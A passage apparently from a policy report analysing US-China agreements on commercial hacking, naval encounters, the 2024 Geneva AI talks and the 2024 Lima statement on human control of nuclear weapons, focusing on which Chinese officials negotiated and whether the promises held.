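By 2018 Chinese hackers were again targeting companies in industries that Beijing considered important, such as aerospace and semiconductors. Specialists took a while to agree that the promise had failed. In July the cyber policy expert James Lewis said that "most people think it's holding" (Mitchell, 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). In November Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

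On 20 December 2018 American prosecutors announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two Chinese men who allegedly belonged to the hacking group APT10 and worked for a Tianjin company in association with the city's State Security Bureau. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the group's campaigns had lasted more than a decade and continued into 2018. In one campaign, the department said, the hackers broke into firms that store and manage other companies' data, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries (*Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*). Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 promise (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Neither man has stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

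If the charges are right, the PLA hacked less even though it was absent from the dialogue, while the Ministry of State Security took part and became the main offender. That is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if the United States had been negotiating with the wrong Chinese bodies. The American side's old counterparts also kept their influence. Guo Shengkun, who had chaired the dialogue, took over Meng's commission in October 2017 and was overseeing the accused ministry when prosecutors announced the charges.

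Part of the problem may have been that Guo's commission sets policy for the security services but does not supervise every contractor of a city bureau. FireEye had already doubted that Beijing directed all of the 72 groups it studied equally, since they also included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. But the prosecutors had announced charges in three other cases in the last few months of 2018, all linked to a branch of the same ministry, which makes it less convincing to blame a few unruly contractors.

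The wording of the promise also gave the ministry's hackers a defence. The two presidents' ban depended on the intent behind a theft, which an outsider could not see even after detecting the theft. An intelligence agency can therefore say that it steals for national security, even when a company later benefits. FireEye found that groups often took material, such as navigation technology, that would be equally useful to an army and a manufacturer.

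### Rules for ships and aircraft

The United States has dealt with China's military from the start on encounters at sea and in the air. In January 1998 the two countries' defence chiefs, William Cohen and Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It commits the defence departments to discuss how their ships and aircraft operate near each other, through annual meetings, working groups and special sessions after an incident. It does not specify how close ships or aircraft may come to each other.

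The agreement was little help in its first crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 American crew members landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days until diplomats negotiated their release. The officers responsible for the agreement held a special meeting about the collision that September.

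Actual rules came in April 2014, when 21 navies, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao. The code sets out standard signals and radio phrases. Under it, captains should keep a safe distance and avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at other ships. It is voluntary and written for naval ships and aircraft.

In November 2014 the US Defense Department and China's defence ministry signed two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on rules of behaviour for encounters, at first only between ships. An annex of September 2015 extended the rules to aircraft, under which aircrew should avoid rude language and unfriendly gestures. A second new annex covered crisis communications. The United States also wanted a mechanism for advance notice of ballistic missile launches. The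 governments never announced one, although China warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

### White hulls and fishing boats

American warships in the South China Sea often meet Chinese vessels that don't belong to the navy. Of the five Chinese vessels that harassed the US surveillance ship *Impeccable* in March 2009, one was a naval ship, two belonged to civilian maritime agencies and two were trawlers. None of the 2014 rules would have applied to the four non-naval vessels.

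The governments knew about the gap, and at the September 2015 summit their coast guards promised to pursue an arrangement equivalent to the rules for naval ships. They have apparently never concluded one, and it is not publicly known which side stopped pursuing it.

China's militias, including its maritime militia, are permanent, formal groups of civilians who operate at the PLA's direction but are separate from its reserves, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A militia boat can look like any other fishing boat. A PLA officer could therefore follow every rule for naval ships and still direct a militia trawler to cut across an American destroyer's bow.

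Something like this may have happened in October 2015, a month after the summit, when the American destroyer *Lassen* sailed past Subi Reef, where China had built an artificial island. Chinese warships followed at a safe distance. According to American press reports, smaller vessels that looked like merchant or fishing boats came much closer and crossed in front of the *Lassen*. It is unclear whether anyone had ordered them to.

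The United States later tried to close the gap without China's agreement. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said in 2019 that he had warned his Chinese counterpart that the navy would treat provocations by China's coast guard or militia the same as those by Chinese warships. The warning did not give Chinese trawler crews any rules to follow.

The rules have not always prevented risky encounters, even between the forces they cover. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* near another reef. In June 2023 another crossed about 150 yards in front of the *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had counted more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The PLA, whose ships and pilots were responsible, had itself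 taken part in the talks. Beijing usually blames such encounters on the Americans for sailing and flying so close to China.

### Missed meetings

In December 2020 the PLA also stayed away from a three-day online meeting under the 1998 agreement. US Indo-Pacific Command said this showed that China did not honour its agreements. The Chinese navy replied that the two sides had not settled the agenda and that the Americans had tried to impose theirs. Both accounts may be partly true, since the PLA could have had a real objection to the agenda and also used it as an excuse not to attend.

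The two sides met online a year later. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled military talks, including the maritime ones.

A working group met again in Honolulu in April 2024, after Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts. The meetings have continued, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026. American officials were reporting fewer dangerous interceptions in early 2024, before the Honolulu meeting, so the PLA's pilots seem to have responded to the better political climate, or to an order that came with it, rather than to the working group's discussions.

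### Comparing the counterparts

| Agreement | Who agreed for China | Bodies bound | Bodies left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise on commercial hacking, 2015 | Xi, after talks led by Meng | The whole government, including the PLA | None in the promise; the PLA was missing from the cybercrime dialogue | Intrusions fell, partly beforehand; theft had resumed by 2018 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Defence minister | Defence ministry and the PLA's sea and air forces | Coast guard, militia | Regular talks with gaps; none in 2020, cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
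| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | PLA Navy | Navy, voluntarily | Coast guard, militia | Common signals in many encounters; some dangerous approaches |
| Memoranda, 2014, and annexes, 2015 | Defence ministry | Military ships and aircraft | Coast guard, militia | Rules for ships and aircraft; risky interceptions rose from 2021, then fell |

The maritime talks matched negotiators to forces most closely, with naval officers discussing naval ships. This gave the two sides a common vocabulary but did not keep a quarrel over Taiwan from disrupting the meetings. The negotiators of the 2015 promise on hacking were less closely matched to the forces involved, yet it produced the largest measured change in behaviour, at least for a while. Four agreements are too few to prove anything, and hacking and seamanship differ in many other ways. But the agreements suggest that negotiating with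 the right officials makes a promise easier to carry out but does not make Beijing want to keep it.

### Sanctions, reorganisation and loopholes

American pressure explains the early events in the cyber case well. FireEye's figures were still high in April 2014 and began to fall around the time the United States charged the five officers. Reports about sanctions came shortly before Meng's trip, and Kevin Mandia of FireEye counted the threat among the things that had helped, according to NDTV. Pressure could also explain why the hacking resumed, because a threat works only if the other side expects to avoid punishment by complying. Segal suggests that once the Trump administration had imposed tariffs and blocked sales of technology, Chinese officials may have seen little to gain by keeping the promise.

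The PLA's reorganisation explains who did the hacking better than it explains why hacking declined. At the end of 2015 Xi put the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, which was meant to prepare for war rather than steal from companies. Most foreign cyber espionage moved to the Ministry of State Security. The new force was created too late to have started the decline, which dates from mid-2014. Xi's campaign against officers who used state resources for private ends began before that force was created, and may have stopped some of their hacking for private gain.

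If Xi had already decided on the change, he gave up little by promising it. Adam Kozy, a security consultant who testified to the US commission, thinks the move to the Ministry of State Security gave China an "off ramp" in the 2015 negotiations. Segal's other, similar explanation is that Beijing may have planned all along to continue with more skilful hackers, while saving Xi's visit and winning credit abroad for a reform it wanted anyway. China also made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain. Nobody outside the leadership can tell whether this was the plan or whether China made a sincere promise and abandoned it when relations soured, because hacking would have fallen and then returned in either case.

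The difference would matter a great deal for an AI agreement. Suppose China promised to stop one laboratory from training models for cyberattacks, just as it was moving the work to another. The Americans would see the first laboratory's activity drop and might think the promise had worked. A promise that covered the activity wherever it took place would be harder to evade but, as the 2015 promise shows, also harder to check.

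The deliberate use of forces that an agreement doesn't cover is a more plausible explanation at sea than in cyberspace, where the 2015 promise formally covered everyone. In 2015 China could argue that its defence ministry could not sign for the coast guard, which belonged to a civilian agency. That argument no longer held after 2018, when the coast guard became part of the People's Armed Police, which is under the Central Military Commission, as is the navy. The two forces clearly work together, though not always well. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal.

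China has reasons to use these vessels besides avoiding an agreement with Washington. The coast guard and the militia spend most of their time confronting Philippine and other Asian boats, and would do so even without the 2014 rules. Using coast guard ships also lets Beijing present a territorial dispute as law enforcement. But since 2018 a single commission has been able to order the coast guard to follow the navy's rules, and could do the same for the militia with slightly more difficulty. It has not told the United States of any such order.

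## The 2024 Geneva talks

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. They agreed on almost nothing, and more than two years passed before another round. Some Americans blame the people Beijing sent. Both governments published the list of agencies that took part, so outsiders can check this complaint better than most others about Chinese negotiators.

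### Six months of preparation

Xi and Biden agreed to the talks at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi seemed convinced that the two countries needed a channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Xi and Wang were in much less of a hurry than the Americans and expected a long process. In Beijing in April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed to hold the meeting, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

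The two governments announced slightly different agendas. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) gives a single subject, how each government understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI systems. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that China's Foreign Ministry listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item gave the Chinese side an opening to raise American limits on chip sales.

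American officials expected little from the talks. They told reporters beforehand that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and were not aiming for any particular deliverable, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that American policies for protecting technology were "not up for negotiation". One official said the focus was on how each side defined risk and safety, The Washington Post reported. Han (2024) noted in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that nobody expected a joint statement.

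Other news from Washington that month gave the Chinese delegation more reasons to talk about trade. On 8 May, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to restrict exports of AI systems themselves, including the files that contain a model's parameters. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that the bill would also have let the Commerce Department stop Americans from working with foreigners on AI systems it considered a security risk. Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was also preparing to keep the most advanced American models from China. A Chinese official of any background would probably have raised these plans at the talks on 14 May.

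### Who was in the room

The talks lasted seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2024). The table uses the governments' lists of the two delegations and groups the members by what each one controlled.

| Role | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the delegation | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North American and Oceanian department | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology |
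| Coordinating other agencies | Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission; NDRC | White House |
| Civilian AI rules, standards and research | CAC, MIIT, MOST | Commerce Department |
| Export controls | Nobody listed | Commerce Department |
| Armed forces | Nobody listed | Nobody listed |
| Police and intelligence | Nobody listed | Nobody listed |

China sent people from most of the civilian agencies that would have to carry out a promise about AI models. If about nine people came from six bodies, most of those bodies sent only one or two. Neither government named anyone below the heads of delegation, so it is not public whether the CAC sent an engineer who tests chatbots, who could have answered detailed questions, or an official who handles foreign contacts, who might only have taken notes.

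The Americans had told reporters that they would discuss AI's role in military and national security affairs. But the list of delegates included nobody from the Pentagon, the PLA or China's defence ministry.

The Commerce Department's presence matters because it administers the American controls on chips. It also housed the US government's AI safety institute, so its officials could have discussed either subject. The Chinese delegates complained about the chip restrictions to the agency that could have eased them, but the White House had ruled out such a bargain before the talks. Beijing's choice of delegates therefore had no bearing on the outcome.

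### The two readouts

The next day, a National Security Council spokesperson issued the American account of the talks, and Yang's department posted the Chinese one on social media. The table compares the White House text with the Chinese text, which Geopolitechs published in full.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
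| What the two sides discussed | Their approaches to AI safety and managing risk | Technological risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Development | AI can help rich and poor countries develop if it is safe, secure and trustworthy | Both sides described how they use AI to help the economy and society |
| Principles | AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
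| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus on safe AI | The UN should be the main channel for a framework and standards with wide support |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American restrictions and pressure on China over AI |
| Common ground | Not stated | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what Xi and Biden agreed in San Francisco |

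The two governments' accounts of the meeting overlap more than the later quarrel about it suggests. Both cover safety and development, and both governments wanted to keep talking. But the only conclusion about AI itself that China attributed to both sides was that it brings opportunities and risks, which commits neither government to anything. Each government left out the other's complaint. The White House statement, for example, does not mention that chips came up.

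Neither account explains its complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the White House did not say what kind of misuse it meant. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Military uses are at least as likely, since an American official had told reporters before the meeting that Chinese AI often undermined American and allied security.

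Neither readout contains anything about nuclear weapons, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. The officials seem to have discussed nuclear weapons, though, because Bloomberg reported that both sides stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons, and the State Department was pressing China to do the same. Scharre (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, called such a commitment "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI. The delegates in Geneva did not agree on human control of nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi did six months later, in the Lima statement.

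The Chinese readout mostly restates positions that the Foreign Ministry takes at the UN. The regulators' contribution seems to be limited to one clause, in which each side describes its measures for governing AI. Yang's department ran the delegation and also wrote the public account, so a useful exchange between the CAC and the Commerce Department could have gone unrecorded.

### What the Americans remember

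The most detailed public accounts date from spring 2026, when the two governments were preparing to talk again. Four people who had attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly moved on to export controls. The newspaper did not name the four or give their nationalities, but they sound like Americans. Their account of high hopes also fits poorly with the briefings of May 2024, in which officials were careful to promise nothing. Perhaps the American delegates privately hoped for more, or their disappointment grew after no second round followed.

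Rush Doshi, who made the best-known complaint about the delegation, said that Beijing had limited what the talks could achieve by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder describes Doshi as the leader of the negotiations. He had been deputy senior director for China and Taiwan at the National Security Council and had helped staff the Woodside summit, according to his website. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Sue Mi Terry and Rush Doshi as Asia Fellows* said he would start there on 15 April, a month before the meeting. He was therefore probably not at the meeting, although he could well have known what Washington had asked for during the preparations and whom Beijing had offered to send.

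Doshi's complaint, as The Decoder reports it, is also too simple. Four of the six Chinese bodies in Geneva regulate AI, plan its development or manage research. Doshi may have meant only that a diplomat led the delegation, which is true. That diplomat, Yang, could not make commitments on the regulators' behalf.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the same mismatch as a difference in purpose. It says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames the combination of American technical experts and Chinese political officials for the drift into trade disputes. It says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, a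 claim that is hard to reconcile with the two readouts.

These writers somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Chhabra and Center held policy posts in the White House and the State Department, much as Yang did in the Foreign Ministry, and any engineers they brought had less senior roles. But the Americans had chosen leaders who, unlike Yang, worked on technology every day.

Sullivan (2026), who was not a delegate, gives a milder verdict in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He writes that the meeting had no significant results but that the two sides identified important areas of risk for further work. He does not list these areas. As the official responsible for the policy, he has some interest in showing that the talks achieved something.

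### The Chinese side of the story

No Chinese delegate appears to have given a comparable public account, so descriptions of what happened in the meeting come largely from Americans. Officials still working for the Chinese government have little to gain by talking to journalists, while several of the Americans had left office by 2026 and could speak freely. Chinese commentary from the weeks after the meeting gives some indication of how the American requests sounded to the Chinese side.

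Scholars quoted in the state press blamed Washington. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought American officials' remarks before the talks showed that the hardliners would not change, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University welcomed the new channel as a way to avoid misjudgements, but told Xu and Yang that American attempts to contain China had made the dialogue harder. Criticism of the Chinese delegation would have been unlikely in state media.

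Geopolitechs, written by a former practitioner of international law who had taken part in several expert discussions that spring, called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and said it was a success that the two governments had sat down calmly at all. In the discussions he attended, the Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI, and therefore about where American export controls would stop.

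Some of those Chinese experts also thought their country was ahead in regulation. Chinese companies had binding duties, such as checking that their training data was legal, while the United States relied on voluntary promises. The White House had an executive order on AI, but nobody knew whether it would survive the November election. A Chinese official who believed all this would have wondered why the Americans were asking about China's safeguards when they could not guarantee their own.

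This also helps explain the word "academic". Geopolitechs wrote in May 2024 that governments might still need concrete research to prove that catastrophic risks from AI exist. Its author followed the subject closely and favoured cooperation, so the delegates may have been giving their honest opinion when they expressed a similar view. Sullivan also told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese found the American talk of loss of control a bit abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI.

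Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in highly general AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as its officials claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American developments closely, and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained about their lack of computing power. But most of his evidence comes from 2026 and concerns companies. A department head at the Foreign Ministry could easily have known much less about AI in 2024 than an engineer at a Chinese AI company.

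Including specialists in the delegation might have changed the conversation if Yang and his colleagues did not understand the danger. But if they understood it and played it down to get concessions on chips, the specialists would have followed the same instructions. Geopolitechs makes the first explanation more plausible than Remler allows, though a delegation can doubt a risk and still use the other side's worry about it.

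### What the Chinese delegation asked for

The Chinese representatives tried to get the tightening limits on technology transfers reversed and suggested that the two countries consider joint AI research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The delegation could have followed up on the research proposal because it included MOST. Washington had ruled out joint research in advance because it did not want to help China catch up.

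Each side asked for things the other was unable or unwilling to give. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The American position in 2024 would have done little to reassure them, because the United States was asking China to discuss restraint on the most advanced systems while continuing to restrict the chips needed to build them.

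The Americans kept chip controls separate from safety because easing the controls in return for safety promises would have given China an immediate benefit in exchange for commitments that Americans had no good way to check. Singer also opposes such a "chips for safety" deal for 2026, but still thinks that talks on testing are worthwhile. Because the Geneva talks excluded both chips and research, however, the Chinese delegates gained little except a better understanding of American fears.

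### The second round that never came

In May, neither government announced a date for another meeting, but the Chinese readout called Geneva the "first meeting" of a dialogue, which implied more would follow. In early June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in continuing. He suggested the two governments could tell each other how they were trying to keep advanced AI systems in line with human values, China-US Focus reported. According to the article, later rounds might include more senior officials and the two defence departments.

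Sullivan and Wang met near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold the second round "at an appropriate time", a phrase diplomats use when they have no date or do not want to give one. Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* attributed the plan for a second round to Beijing, so China was at least willing to be seen as continuing the dialogue.

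By then the American election was ten weeks away. Any understanding reached that autumn would have depended on a president who was leaving office, so a Chinese official could sensibly have preferred to wait for the winner. The wider relationship did not help either. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, had warned a week after Geneva that the general state of relations would affect how well later talks went, and in July China had suspended the nuclear talks. It did not publicly suspend the AI dialogue, and neither government has explained why the second round did not take place that year.

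After January 2025 the main obstacle was in Washington. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it favoured a much more hands-off approach to AI and did not seem interested. Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm, and says the two governments then argued about chips and computing power instead. Attitudes in the White House changed only in response to Anthropic's Mythos, a model announced in April 2026 that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems.

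### Would other delegates have done better?

A Chinese team led by the CAC would have made the day's talks more useful. Its officials could have explained how the filing system worked, which questions companies had to ask their models and how often models failed. The Americans could have described their own attempts to provoke dangerous answers. The two sides might have left with a shared list of terms and the names of people to call. MacCarthy and Schonander want roughly the same from the talks that began in 2026.

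But Chinese regulators had little to say about the most extreme risks in May 2024. The CAC's tests dealt almost entirely with content, and TC260's risk framework, CnAISDA and Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds all came later. The American safety institute was only a few months old. Specialists from both countries would have spent much of the seven hours explaining what they could not yet measure.

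Even an expert Chinese delegation could not have turned the meeting into a joint project, because the Americans had banned technical collaboration. It could clearly have described testing methods in general terms, since the Americans had asked for an exchange on technical risks. But the ban probably covered running the same test on two models or working together on a better test.

Sending the Foreign Ministry's Arms Control Department instead of Yang's department would probably not have changed much. The Arms Control Department has more experience with limits and verification, but the Americans also learned little at the nuclear talks six months earlier, where it led the Chinese side.

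A more senior Chinese delegation leader might have made a greater difference, since a vice premier with a wide mandate could have answered an American proposal on the spot. But the Americans made no proposal that needed such an answer, and they did not send anyone of similar rank. A vice premier would most likely have pressed harder on chips, since he would have had more authority to trade concessions.

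The most obvious gap in the Chinese delegation was the lack of a PLA officer, who could have heard American concerns about military AI directly and perhaps explained in general terms how Chinese commanders supervise automated weapons. But the PLA seems very unlikely to have sent anyone to a meeting that the Pentagon did not attend, and an officer who did come would have been even less likely to depart from a prepared text. The Biden administration would have had to ask for defence officials on both sides from the start, when the two armed forces had resumed contact only a few months before.

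Beijing also chose this delegation to suit its apparent aim for the talks, a steadier relationship. When Beijing was preparing for the new dialogue in July 2026, a source told Quartz (2026) that it wanted technical engagement rather than political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries to send. China had the same ministries in 2024 and could have put a different one in charge. If it had replaced Yang with an engineer but kept the same aims, the discussion would have improved more than the outcome.

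A better first meeting could still have had some effect later. If the CAC and the American safety institute had agreed to exchange information every few months, their staff might have met again in the summer without waiting for Sullivan and Wang to arrange it. Working contacts between specialists sometimes continue even when their leaders' attitudes change. After January 2025, however, these contacts would have continued only if the new American administration had been willing to talk to the CAC's staff.

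## Agreements made by the leaders themselves

If no Chinese ministry can speak for all the others, the United States could try to settle AI questions with Xi directly. Xi heads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission (CMC), so he can give instructions to regulators, diplomats and generals. Sarah Beran led preparations for several of Biden's meetings with Xi, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China Global Podcast*. She told The Wire China in 2026 that meetings between the leaders are the most effective way to make progress with China on any issue, because they send a "demand signal" to every ministry.

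A stronger version of this argument is that only Xi can make commitments on AI for China. The best evidence for it comes from two of his meetings with Biden, in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and in Lima a year later.

### Woodside and the pledge that did not appear

In June 2023, months before the Woodside summit, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan called for a global accord to prevent AI from authorising a nuclear strike without a human taking part in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Four days before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the two presidents were expected to go further and ban AI in weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads.

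On 15 November Biden announced only that the two governments would "get our experts together" to discuss the risks and safety of AI, as Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) reported. Chinese state media also said the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to End and Kemp (2023).

The sources may have described what some American officials hoped for. Matt Murray, a senior US diplomat, had said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI, and neither government had shown signs of accepting a binding limit on its weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests three reasons why even the nuclear part failed. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons, so it had nothing new to offer in return. Chinese officials may also have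 distrusted the idea simply because Americans had proposed it.

Other governments hesitated too. In February 2023 the United States put a similar nuclear clause into a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join. By November it had removed the clause because some of the governments it consulted were not ready to accept it.

Biden's aides said after the summit that Sullivan would keep discussing the nuclear question with Wang Yi, so the presidents had in effect handed it back to their officials. The proposal for AI talks had also come from officials. Sullivan said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026) that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared it for the two presidents to approve.

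Xi brought to his meeting with Biden several of the officials who would have to carry out any promise about civilian AI. The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year* lists Cai Qi, who had recently taken over the cyberspace commission, Wang Yi, NDRC head Zheng Shanjie and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao. It names no PLA officer, but the list may be incomplete.

### The Lima statement

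American officials kept publicly asking China to promise that AI would never control its nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia like its own, according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. In June Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American team in Geneva, was still urging every country to make the commitment, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In September China declined to endorse the document from the Seoul summit on military AI, which called for human control over "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

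Xi and Biden made the statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents. China published a main readout and a longer summary by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two readouts together.

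| Subject | American readout | Chinese main readout | Chinese spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | Address them and improve AI safety | Not mentioned | Deal with them and make AI safer |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same words | Same words |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Not mentioned | Consider the risks seriously and take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
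| Cooperation | Improve it and promote AI for good | Same | Same |

The American readout and the spokesperson's summary match so closely that negotiators must have settled the text beforehand. In the English versions, the nuclear promise does not mention AI, though it comes right after a passage about AI. The connection is clearer in Han and Yang's Chinese-language Xinhua report, which puts the promise in the same sentence as the two countries' dialogue on AI governance.

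Sullivan and Wang were the main channel for preparing Biden's meetings with Xi. They met for more than 12 hours over two days in Bangkok in January 2024, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024). They met again near Beijing in August, and AI was on the agenda both times. Sullivan has said that the nuclear sentence took "nearly a year" to negotiate and, elsewhere, "more than a year". Either could be right if serious work began around the time of the Woodside meeting, which was a year and a day before the Lima meeting.

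Before the Woodside summit, a former White House official told Breaking Defense that such a promise was "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan later wrote that no serious security matter is low-hanging fruit with the Chinese government. Beijing was usually suspicious of American proposals. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

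When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since China refused the Seoul text two months earlier, he would not speak for Beijing (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024). The narrower wording probably helped win Beijing's agreement. Beijing may also have preferred a statement between two equal powers to a document drafted by American allies. Biden had only two months left in office, so he could not press Xi for much more. No public account explains what part the PLA played in the decision.

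### What the nuclear sentence covers

The promise applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had earlier made a much broader promise, to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision.

Suppose an AI system that reads satellite data mistakes a space launch for an attack on China. A second program recommends an immediate nuclear strike and ranks the targets. Xi has ten minutes, trusts both programs and gives the order. China would have kept its promise from Lima, because a human made the decision. Under the broader American wording, people would also have had to take part in the warning and advice that led to the decision. That might not have prevented the mistake, but someone could have questioned the satellite data before it reached Xi.

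The Lima statement does not say whether software may carry out a launch order once a human has given it, and it does not limit the use of AI in planning. The presidents promised much less than the Los Angeles Times later suggested when it described the accord as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, a term that normally includes warning and communications. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. He suggests bringing in the other nuclear powers and working out detailed ways to assess and control the risks.

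The leaders' only agreement on conventional weapons is the sentence about being prudent and responsible. China gave up nothing by accepting it, because it had already asked all countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China's main readout still left the sentence out, possibly to save space, since it also left out the passage on AI risks. But a PLA officer who read only that version would not have learned that the presidents had discussed conventional weapons.

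Neither government offered the other a way to check compliance. The United States can count Chinese missile silos by satellite, but satellite images cannot show whether the advice on a commander's screen came from a person or a program. An inspector would need access to some of the most secret rooms in China, and Chinese inspectors would want the same access in the United States.

### A political promise

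The Lima statement is a political commitment without legal force. Nobody signed a common document, and each government published its own account. The presidents "affirmed the need" for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. Neither government announced that it would send the text to its legislature. A binding version would also have been hard for Biden because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, American law arguably prevents a president from accepting such a limit without Congress.

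A political promise depends on the people who made it, and Biden was about to leave office. When a reporter asked whether Trump had given any assurance that he would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." Xi stayed in office, so China was probably more likely than the United States to keep the promise.

Sullivan hoped the statement would lead to more work on nuclear risks, but in May 2026 China was still refusing to talk about the growth of its arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

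### Did it take Xi?

The order of events in 2024 supports the claim that only Xi can commit China. American officials repeatedly asked for the promise, but the Geneva talks ended without it, and China suspended the nuclear talks in July. The two presidents then made the promise when they met. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls their statement the most significant result of a modest series of talks.

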